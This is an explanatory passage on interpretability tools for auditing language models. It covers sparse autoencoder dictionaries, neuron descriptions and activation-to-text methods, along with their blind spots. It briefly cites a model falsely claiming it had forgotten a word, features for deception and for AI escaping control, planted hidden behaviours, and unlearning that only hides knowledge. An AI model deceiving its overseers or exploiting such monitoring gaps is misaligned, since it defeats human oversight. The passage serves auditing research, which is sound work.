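Training produces a dictionary of numbered directions without names. To label an entry, researchers run the model on a large body of text, record the entry's strength at every token, and read the passages where it is highest. Templeton and colleagues looked at the top 20 passages. One entry in a dictionary for the model Claude 3 Sonnet responded to a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. It might have been detecting Python mistakes or misspellings in general, so they tried other inputs. The entry also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, and to division by zero, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, and suspected that other entries represent other kinds of code errors.

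Nobody can do this by hand for millions of entries, so researchers have a language model write a label from the passages, then test whether a model that sees only the label can predict where the entry is active. A label can do well on this test and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe an entry that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores high under one automated method because it covers every case where the entry is active, even though it also covers many where the entry is inactive. They found that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their entries become more specific.

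A label can also fit only an entry's strong activations. Templeton and colleagues chose four entries whose meaning seemed plain and, for each one, asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activating passages matched the label. Passages that activated an entry strongly matched its label consistently, but those that activated it weakly matched less often. The entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, responded weakly to other landmarks in San Francisco. They had more difficulty measuring recall, which is how reliably an entry responds when its concept is present. An auditor needs to know an entry's recall before treating its inactivity as evidence of anything.

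### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues extracted readable features from a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published three dictionaries for activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token. The Golden Gate Bridge entry responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text. Other entries responded to deception, the pursuit of power and biological weapons. They warned against reading much into these entries, since knowing about lies is different from lying.

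Two weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a TopK dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. They trained it on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five sixths of the way through the model.

Both dictionaries left a good deal out. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. For a more informative measure, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions during a run and tested how well the model still predicted text. It did about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing a layer harms a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. An auditor who reads that a dictionary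 preserves 98% of a model's performance should therefore ask what the comparison was.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no estimate of how many features exist "or how we'd know we got all of them", and that this might not be the right way to think about it. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of the full set, and that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), published alongside the GPT-4 dictionary, suggests that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. Larger models also seem to need larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues held the number of active entries constant and needed more total entries to reach the same reconstruction error on larger models in the GPT-4 family.

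### What the dictionaries leave out

There is good evidence that much of the missing part of an activation is not noise, so an auditor cannot safely ignore it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. To search for each borough's entry, they gave the model the borough's name, labelled the five most active entries and had a person judge whether any label picked out that borough.

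Whether a concept gets its own entry depends heavily on how often it occurs. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and found a similar pattern in all four. A concept has an even chance of getting an entry when it occurs slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of entries that are ever active. N was about 12 million for the largest dictionary. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens to have an even chance, the dictionary would need around a billion active entries, about 80 times as many as the largest one had.

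This is a problem for safety audits, which often search for something rare. The SAEs' training text also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, so a behaviour confined to those conversations was unlikely to get an entry. But the reconstruction can still contain information that has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The auditor would then have to recognise the combination.

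Another part of the error may remain no matter how many entries a dictionary of this kind has. Gao and colleagues found that a curve fitted their measurements much better when it included a term that does not shrink as entries are added. With 32 active entries per token, their formula for GPT-4 implies that a dictionary of 16 million entries leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained, and that about 20% would remain even with far more entries. They could not tell whether this remainder was noise or some structure that a sum of a few directions does not capture. The formula must fail for large enough dictionaries, because a dictionary with one entry for every possible activation would reconstruct everything perfectly. Such a dictionary would be useless for understanding the model, so a small reconstruction error is not enough to show that a dictionary is useful.

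### Splitting, absorption and dead entries

The size of the dictionary also changes what the entries mean. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two in its place and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific, a pattern called feature splitting. Some concepts appeared only at larger sizes, such as a group of earthquake entries in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest. No dictionary size is obviously the right one, so an auditor who finds one entry for deception should also examine the entries with similar directions, which often have related meanings.

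The penalty on activity also causes a related defect called absorption. Suppose a model represents "city" as (1, 0) and whatever is peculiar to London as (0, 1). London is a city, so its activation is (1, 1). A dictionary with those two directions would reconstruct this activation with both entries at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the second entry had the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, it could reconstruct the activation equally well by itself at strength 1.41, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "city" entry is inactive on London. An auditor who had labelled this entry after reading about Paris and Tokyo would have no reason to suspect the gap. Similarly, an entry for deception might completely miss one common kind of deception because another entry had absorbed it.

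Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, list absorption among the defects that earlier studies had documented, along with sensitivity to the seed (the random numbers from which training starts). They cite Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. An auditor can check whether an entry depends on the seed by training a second SAE with a new seed and looking for the same entry, though this doubles the training compute.

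Many entries in a large dictionary never become active. Templeton and colleagues counted an entry as dead if it did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of entries were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live entries. Gao and colleagues kept the dead share to 7%, partly by starting the encoder and decoder with matching weights. Their dictionary had about 15 million live entries, even though it had fewer than half as many entries in total as Templeton's largest. Amodei's figure of "over 30 million features" for Claude 3 Sonnet appears to include dead entries. Counting only the 12 million live entries, the dictionary would cover about 1% of a billion concepts instead of 3%.

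### Comparisons with random baselines

The labels and scores might still be good evidence that the live entries correspond to something in the model. Two groups tested this by checking whether SAEs score similarly when they have much less to find or learn.

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. To match the data, they trained four SAE designs with 3,200 entries each and about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

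The designs differed even more when all the features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active entries over a whole batch of activations instead of for each one, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from almost entirely the wrong features. This would also explain how different seeds can produce different dictionaries with similar errors.

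For real activations the right answer is unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. They used Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters, and dictionaries of 73,728 entries. In one variant the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another the encoder's weights did. A third, "soft-frozen" variant allowed the directions to change, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

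| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen directions | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Accuracy of the best single entry as a probe | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The rows come from SAEs with different designs and numbers of active entries, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The most damaging result is from probing, where entries with random directions did as well as trained ones at tasks such as recognising sentiment, presumably because some of 73,728 directions will match almost any simple concept by chance. Finding one entry that separates lies from honest replies with 70% accuracy would therefore be weak evidence that the SAE had isolated deception.

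The soft-frozen results are less surprising than they look, because the constraint leaves training plenty of room to learn. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. The two strictly random variants explained much less of the variance and were worse at editing facts, and only about 30% of the entries in the random-encoder variant got label scores above 0.7, so trained SAEs do learn something. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

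Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model instead of the SAE. In Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the original and randomised models, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 entries from each SAE, and tested whether it could use the labels to recognise the tokens on which an entry was active. The scores for the two versions overlapped in the largest model, with a clearer gap in the smallest models.

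SAE entries from a network with random weights can get high label scores even though the network has learned nothing about language, so a high score alone is not evidence that an entry reflects something learned. This is probably because each token still enters the random network as its own consistent list of numbers, which later layers scramble but do not erase. An SAE can then recover "the word *river*" and receive an accurate label for it. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random list every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

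The entries did differ in what they responded to. In the random models, they tended to respond to one token or a few. In trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens, especially in deeper layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. An auditor can use this as a quick check, because an entry labelled "deception" that responds only to the word "lie" might also have appeared in an untrained network.

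### Comparisons with ordinary probes

One practical test of SAEs is whether they help with a useful task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAEs did not help detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect and needed little compute. According to a summary of the report, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, the team had expected a probe limited to a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it seemed less likely to pick up minor accidents of the training data. Because of this and parallel work, they gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

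Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion over a range of datasets. SAE probes sometimes outperformed the other methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same study, describes a pattern of promising SAE results disappearing once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. Moustafa and colleagues found no consistent benefit in lie detection either.

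The reconstruction error is a partial explanation. The encoder discards some information that a probe on the full activation could use. To compensate, the sparse code would have to make the remaining information easier for a probe to use, and apparently it did not on these tasks. An ordinary probe is the better choice when an auditor has labelled examples of the property.

### Searching without labels

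These comparisons all started from properties that had already been labelled, so they don't test the main argument for SAEs, which concerns properties nobody has labelled. Templeton and colleagues made that argument before the negative results appeared. They told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in its context, and the model claimed to have complied. One of the entries active just before this false claim was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. They say they might not have predicted this, so they would have had no reason to train a probe for it.

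Researchers have disagreed about how a small model trained to play the board game Othello represents the board. They first looked for signals meaning "black piece here" and "white piece here", but the model instead represented whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was. A probe trained for the wrong categories could mislead a researcher about how the model represents the board, while an SAE does not require anyone to choose the categories beforehand.

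The search can be quick. The auditor gives the model a few prompts of interest and a few similar but harmless ones, then lists the entries active only on the first group. When Templeton and colleagues compared questions such as "How are you doing?" with a question about the weather, the list included an entry for insincere replies such as "I'm fine" and one for AI systems that escape human control. They stress that neither finding implies malicious goals, since the model might use such entries for something as ordinary as explaining that it is harmless.

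In a few cases, they also built probes from the same handful of prompts. They could not interpret the probe directions from the passages that activated them most, and most of these directions did not change the model's behaviour as expected, even where the corresponding SAE entries did. However, a handful of examples is very little data for a probe, and they left open whether the SAE entries' advantage would matter in practice.

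Kantamneni and colleagues later also tested SAEs on discovery tasks, such as finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data in a dataset. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods without them achieved similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also lists three earlier successes, in which SAEs helped to remove bias from a classifier, to find undesirable features in a model trained on human preferences, and to stop a model from writing a certain type of code when labelled data were scarce. All three were detailed case studies, and the rigour of their comparisons varied.

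Despite the negative results, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that some future form of SAE might prove useful for understanding and monitoring models, and that it is reasonable to keep working towards one. On the present evidence, an SAE is a fair way to generate ideas about a model when there are no labels, but it is unclear whether it does so better than methods that take fewer resources, such as having a language model search the transcripts. Auditing games, in which investigators look for a planted behaviour, allow a more direct comparison of the two.

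### Feature lists in an audit report

An auditor can use an SAE entry to support a claim of presence if the entry passes the same tests as a probe. Suppose an entry labelled "concealing information" is active in 70 of 100 transcripts where a model hid something, and in 5 of 100 similar transcripts where it did not. The auditor can report these rates if they used other transcripts to choose the entry. This matters especially for SAEs, because the best of several million entries will separate almost any small set of examples by chance. The auditor should also show that the best entry from an SAE with random directions does worse.

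The label is weaker evidence than the rates. Different researchers might describe the same entry as "concealing information", "secrecy" or "talk of spies", and each label would suggest a different conclusion about the model. A report should therefore print typical passages that activate the entry, including some that activate it only weakly. As with a probe, a causal claim still needs an intervention.

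A list of features cannot show that a model lacks a concept or tendency. An auditor who used the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary to check which London boroughs the model represented would have missed about two in five. A safety concept may be rarer than a borough, and the auditor cannot trust the model to list such concepts as a check on the dictionary. The auditor can report only that certain entries did not activate on certain transcripts. The report should give those entries' recall on known cases, the dictionary's layer, number of live entries and training text, and how much worse the model's predictions become when the reconstruction replaces the activations.

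## Reading individual neurons

An auditor who finds something with an SAE has to ask whether it belongs to the model or to the dictionary. This question doesn't arise for neurons, which are part of the model and can be read without training a second network. Researchers studied neurons first, but many moved to learned features because most neurons in language models seemed to have no single meaning. On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this judgement was mistaken. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), followed on November 10.

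### Why researchers left neurons

Early work on image classifiers found neurons that closely matched recognisable concepts. Results from language models were more discouraging. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric. According to Cammarata, this score means that the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two other discouraging observations: the way a model represents a concept seemed to change from layer to layer, and recalling a single fact seemed to involve many neurons.

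Some evidence supports reading individual neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* probed for over 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers used combinations of neurons to represent many properties, but middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single property. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, reported in 2022 that changing the architecture to use a different activation function increased the share of neurons that appear to match human concepts.

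*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAEs directly by looking for circuits, the sets of connected components that produce a particular behaviour. A circuit is sparse if it has few components, and faithful if those components reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the network. Neuron circuits were as sparse and faithful as SAE circuits, provided the comparison used the neurons' activations rather than the MLP layer's output, the list of numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The individual numbers in that list have no special meaning, for the same reason that those in the stream have none, so they are a poor substitute for neurons.

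### Scoring an automated description

A large model has too many neurons for people to read, so researchers have language models describe them. Cammarata started an early project of this kind at OpenAI, described in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). As with the labels for SAE entries, one model wrote a description of a neuron from passages of text, and another used the description to guess the neuron's activation at each token. The description's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

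The SAE label "stop" scored well although it was too broad, and a description that is too narrow can also score well. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 9 on "Colorado", 6 on "tornado" and 0 on four other tokens. The second model, given the description "the state of Colorado", predicts 9 on "Colorado" and 0 on everything else. The correlation is 0.80, even though the description omits one of the two words that activate the neuron. The score can also be too low. If a neuron has one clear meaning when strongly active but responds weakly to thousands of other tokens, a description of that meaning will not predict the weak responses, and the correlation will fall.

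Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to describing every neuron in a small model. Automated descriptions exist for all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and they cost about 4.6 cents each, or about $21,000 in total.

### The cat-and-car neuron and recursive generalization

One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata looked at the images again and concluded that it detects a V shape. An explanation devised after seeing the images is unconvincing until it predicts the neuron's response to others, which this one seems to do. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, and rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's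 face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata found a similar case in a large language model. A neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Decoding the addresses revealed words with "pr". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this example in *I Can See Everything*.

Cammarata explains most remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one pattern and during training extends to neighbouring patterns, then to patterns near those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition, in which a network puts concepts on the same neuron because they rarely occur together, should instead produce combinations that look close to arbitrary. If neurons grow by generalising, a researcher who follows one through training should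 be able to find the steps that connect its meanings. Cammarata says he has found such steps everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons of a retrained InceptionV1.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible throughout. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger networks had a neuron for each kind. If superposition were a response to a shortage of neurons, the smallest networks should combine unrelated things most often.

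In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit that became the original example of superposition. A car detector appeared to spread its signal across several dog neurons, and they supposed that later neurons recovered the car signal from that combination. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

These observations weaken the early evidence for superposition in image models, but they rest heavily on one researcher's judgement of what counts as legible or related. A long enough chain of small steps could connect almost any two concepts. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Even if InceptionV1 does not use superposition, Elhage and colleagues showed in toy networks that ordinary training can produce it.

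Even if Cammarata is right about the cause, some neurons may be hard to read. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network with two neurons stores only two concepts, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts do not interfere and there is no superposition, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. Similarly, an auditor who sees the "do it yourself" neuron fire cannot tell which of its meanings is present just from knowing how they became connected.

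### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's most quoted figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90% of poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. People soon compared the 90% with the 2023 project's finding that about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable by its most generous measure. Mowshowitz, who thinks well of the essay, warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

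| Model | When | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

The middle row, which Hindustan Times reports, helps separate the causes. GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a more lenient definition or both. Sampling error for 500 neurons is about four percentage points either way, too small to matter much. A difference between the models explains at most the remaining 20 points, and some of those may come from counting positive and negative poles instead of neurons. A neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two successes under the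 new method.

The share of poles that respond to only one feature is useful to know, but a high share doesn't rule out superposition. The triangle from the first section, with Korean at (1, 0), citations at (−0.5, 0.87) and HTTP requests at (−0.5, −0.87), is an example of superposition in which three of the four poles respond to only one feature. The first neuron's positive pole responds only to Korean, the second neuron's positive pole only to citations, and its negative pole only to HTTP requests. The fourth pole, the first neuron's negative side, responds to both citations and HTTP requests, but only at 0.5. An auditor who ignored activations weaker than 0.6 would drop that pole and report that every remaining pole responds to a single feature.

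Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", and the labelling tool missed the connection because it looked only at earlier text. When he examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, he judged that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

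Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of the examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The disagreement is partly about purpose, since a researcher studying how networks learn may be satisfied with counting Trump and MAGA hats as one meaning, but an auditor who wants to know which of them the model is representing in a particular conversation has to count them separately.

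Goodfire also sells interpretability, and IBTimes UK gives its valuation in February 2026 as $1.25 billion. The Qwen3-32B percentages are the company's own estimates, and an outside group would need to repeat the count with a fixed definition before an auditor could rely on them. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, the unexplained 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

### The SwiGLU neuron

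Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, replacing the loose idea of "one main job" with more specific measurements. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLP layers split their neurons into groups and use only a few groups for each token.

Its neurons are more complicated than the ReLU neurons of the first section. Many recent language models use SwiGLU neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream **x**:

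a = SiLU(**g** · **x**) × (**u** · **x**), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weights **g** give the gate reading and the weights **u** give the "up" reading. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero. The neuron has activation a and adds a**d** to the stream, where **d** is another fixed list of weights.

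| Gate reading | Up reading | SiLU of the gate | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

When the gate is open, as in the first two rows, the neuron can add or subtract a large amount of **d**, depending on the sign of the up reading, so researchers describe the two poles separately. An auditor who reads only the passages with the highest activations would miss everything the neuron does at its negative pole.

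### Strong and weak activations

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many of these activations the model needs. On each run they set the weakest 92.2% to zero, keeping about 320 of every 4,096 neurons. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by 2.9%. This means that most neurons contribute little on a given token. It does not mean that 92% of them are useless, because the neurons kept differ from one input to the next.

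If this holds in other models, an auditor has far fewer activations to explain. It also gives some justification for ignoring weak activations when counting meanings, since they mostly don't affect what the model does. But strength is an imperfect guide to importance. The double-negative activations in the table's last row are small but may still matter, and Tigges and colleagues treat them separately, as a way of restoring reasoning.

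An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose a behaviour depends on one token in 10,000, and removing the weak activations raises the loss on that token from 2 to 12. The average loss would rise by only 0.001, or 0.05%. An auditor who plans to ignore weak activations should therefore measure the effect on the behaviour under investigation as well as on ordinary text.

### Subcircuits and modes

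The usual way to interpret a neuron is to collect the passages that activate it and look for a common theme. Tigges and colleagues instead study the neuron's role in the network. For a given activation, they trace which earlier neurons contributed to it and which later neurons it affected. These connections form a subcircuit, and the researchers group similar subcircuits into clusters called modes. Two passages therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both, even when the texts look unrelated.

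Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the large majority of the causal effect. The rest had only a few important modes. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would be right nearly every time, but it would mislead an auditor in the unusual cases that safety audits tend to focus on.

The number of modes also depends on how readily the clustering merges similar subcircuits, so it needs a comparison. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAE entries with random directions did as well as trained ones at some tasks. The equivalent control for neurons is a random direction, which mixes many neurons in arbitrary proportions. If tracing and clustering produced equally tidy modes for random directions, the tidiness would come from the procedure rather than from anything special about neurons.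 Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines for this reason, and anyone who applies the method to another model should repeat them, because the right comparison may change with the model and the clustering threshold.

### Whether the descriptions predict anything

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write the descriptions. An agent can run experiments on a neuron, such as trying new inputs, before describing it, whereas the 2023 method relied only on reading passages. They then tested each description in several ways, using a judge model that could not see the neuron.

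In the detection test, the judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the passages where it didn't fire were random text, which made the test fairly easy. The label "American geography" would also score well for a neuron that fires on Colorado, because few random passages mention either. If the neuron seldom fires in ordinary text, most of the passages that a judge with this accuracy flagged there would be false alarms, as in the earlier example of rare lies. Closely related passages, such as ones about Utah for the Colorado neuron, would test the description better.

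The simulation test is more demanding. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. The judge guesses the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers check how much of the damage these guesses repair. For strong activations, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage, which can be less than 73% of the total. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was repairable, the guesses would repair about 0.0058, or 58% of the total. This is still a better test than a correlation because it gives more weight to errors that affect the model's output.

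Finally, the descriptions were good enough for a model to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description of something merely associated with the real trigger would probably fail this test. But a description can pass and still be incomplete. Someone who knew only that a neuron responds to Colorado could write text that activates it without discovering that it also responds to tornadoes.

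All of this applies mainly to extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions became more accurate as activations grew stronger, and that the model depended more on the strong ones. Their tests partly address Nanda's complaint by requiring a description to predict something, but the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

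### What a neuron adds to the stream

Shone and Dunlap did their work in Anthropic's fellowship programme and published it on November 23, 2026. They also looked beyond the inputs that activate a neuron, but focused on its output. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, **d**, scaled up or down and sometimes with the signs flipped. They used the Jacobian lens to read which words adding **d** makes the model more likely to produce later.

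A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows the advantage. It adds "John" both in questions about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and in questions about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). Judged only by these inputs, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic, and an existing automated description of the inputs that activate it does not mention the name. The gate is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so an auditor would also need to reverse **d** to read the contribution correctly.

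On this measure, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still pass, as the John neuron does. An auditor can use that result directly to learn what the model is about to say, but cannot infer from "John" alone what the model noticed in the prompt.

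Shone and Dunlap also tested the other two reasons for moving away from individual neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them, so an auditor may not need a new vocabulary for each layer. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which confirms that models spread facts across neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an auditor could still read how the model recalled it.

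### Neurons as detectors

If neurons have readable meanings, an auditor should be able to use one as a ready-made probe. Shone and Dunlap (2026) test this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons in open models without labelled examples, using the passages that most activated each neuron, its automated description and the words it made more likely. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

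Like SAE entries, neurons are most useful where no labels exist, and the auditor has to measure a neuron's error rates on transcripts that weren't used to choose it.

Auditors can also compare neurons before and after fine-tuning (training a model further for a particular purpose), which is awkward to do with SAEs. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison for each neuron and found that fine-tuning reused functions from the original model. Differences between the two versions helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in the fine-tuned one. The comparison requires the original weights, which an outside auditor of a commercial model may not get.

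They applied the same comparison to unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A black-box test would show only that the model now answered such questions badly, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

### Combinations of neurons

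Nanda's broader objection is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but it is hard to guarantee a complete picture. This would apply even if every description were correct. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a dangerous plan only when a neuron for socks is also active, and neither description would alarm an auditor.

Some evidence that combinations of neurons matter in practice comes from AlexNet, an old image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components gave a more complete account of the network and were easier to interpret, because AlexNet distributes its representations over many neurons. Cammarata's results on InceptionV1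 suggest that later architectures may have less of this problem, but an auditor would need to check this for each new model.

Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because every explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. He thinks understanding a whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most for safety. On this view, "deception" is a useful starting point but probably too coarse, and an auditor would look for the smaller components that contribute to deceptive behaviour. He also hopes that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls this highly speculative.

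Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, considers MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable already, but predicts that researchers will need other tools for attention layers and the residual stream, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Attention layers have no neurons like those in MLP layers, so an auditor could describe every neuron in a model correctly and still not know why an attention layer carried information from one part of a conversation to another.

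## Translating activations into words

Neuron descriptions do not cover the residual stream, but three recent methods turn its activations into text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a free-form description of an activation, an activation oracle answers questions about it, and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce later. All three produce readable text for almost any activation, whether or not the text is accurate.

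### Descriptions scored by reconstruction

Training a model to describe activations in words is hard because researchers do not know what an activation encodes, so they cannot directly check whether a description is accurate (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead scored each description by how well a second model could rebuild the activation from it.

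An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation itself in place of one token's embedding, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this description and computes an estimate of the activation. If **x** is the activation, z the description and R(z) the estimate, training minimises the average of

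‖**x** − R(z)‖².

This is the reconstruction error of an SAE, with a piece of text in place of the sparse code.

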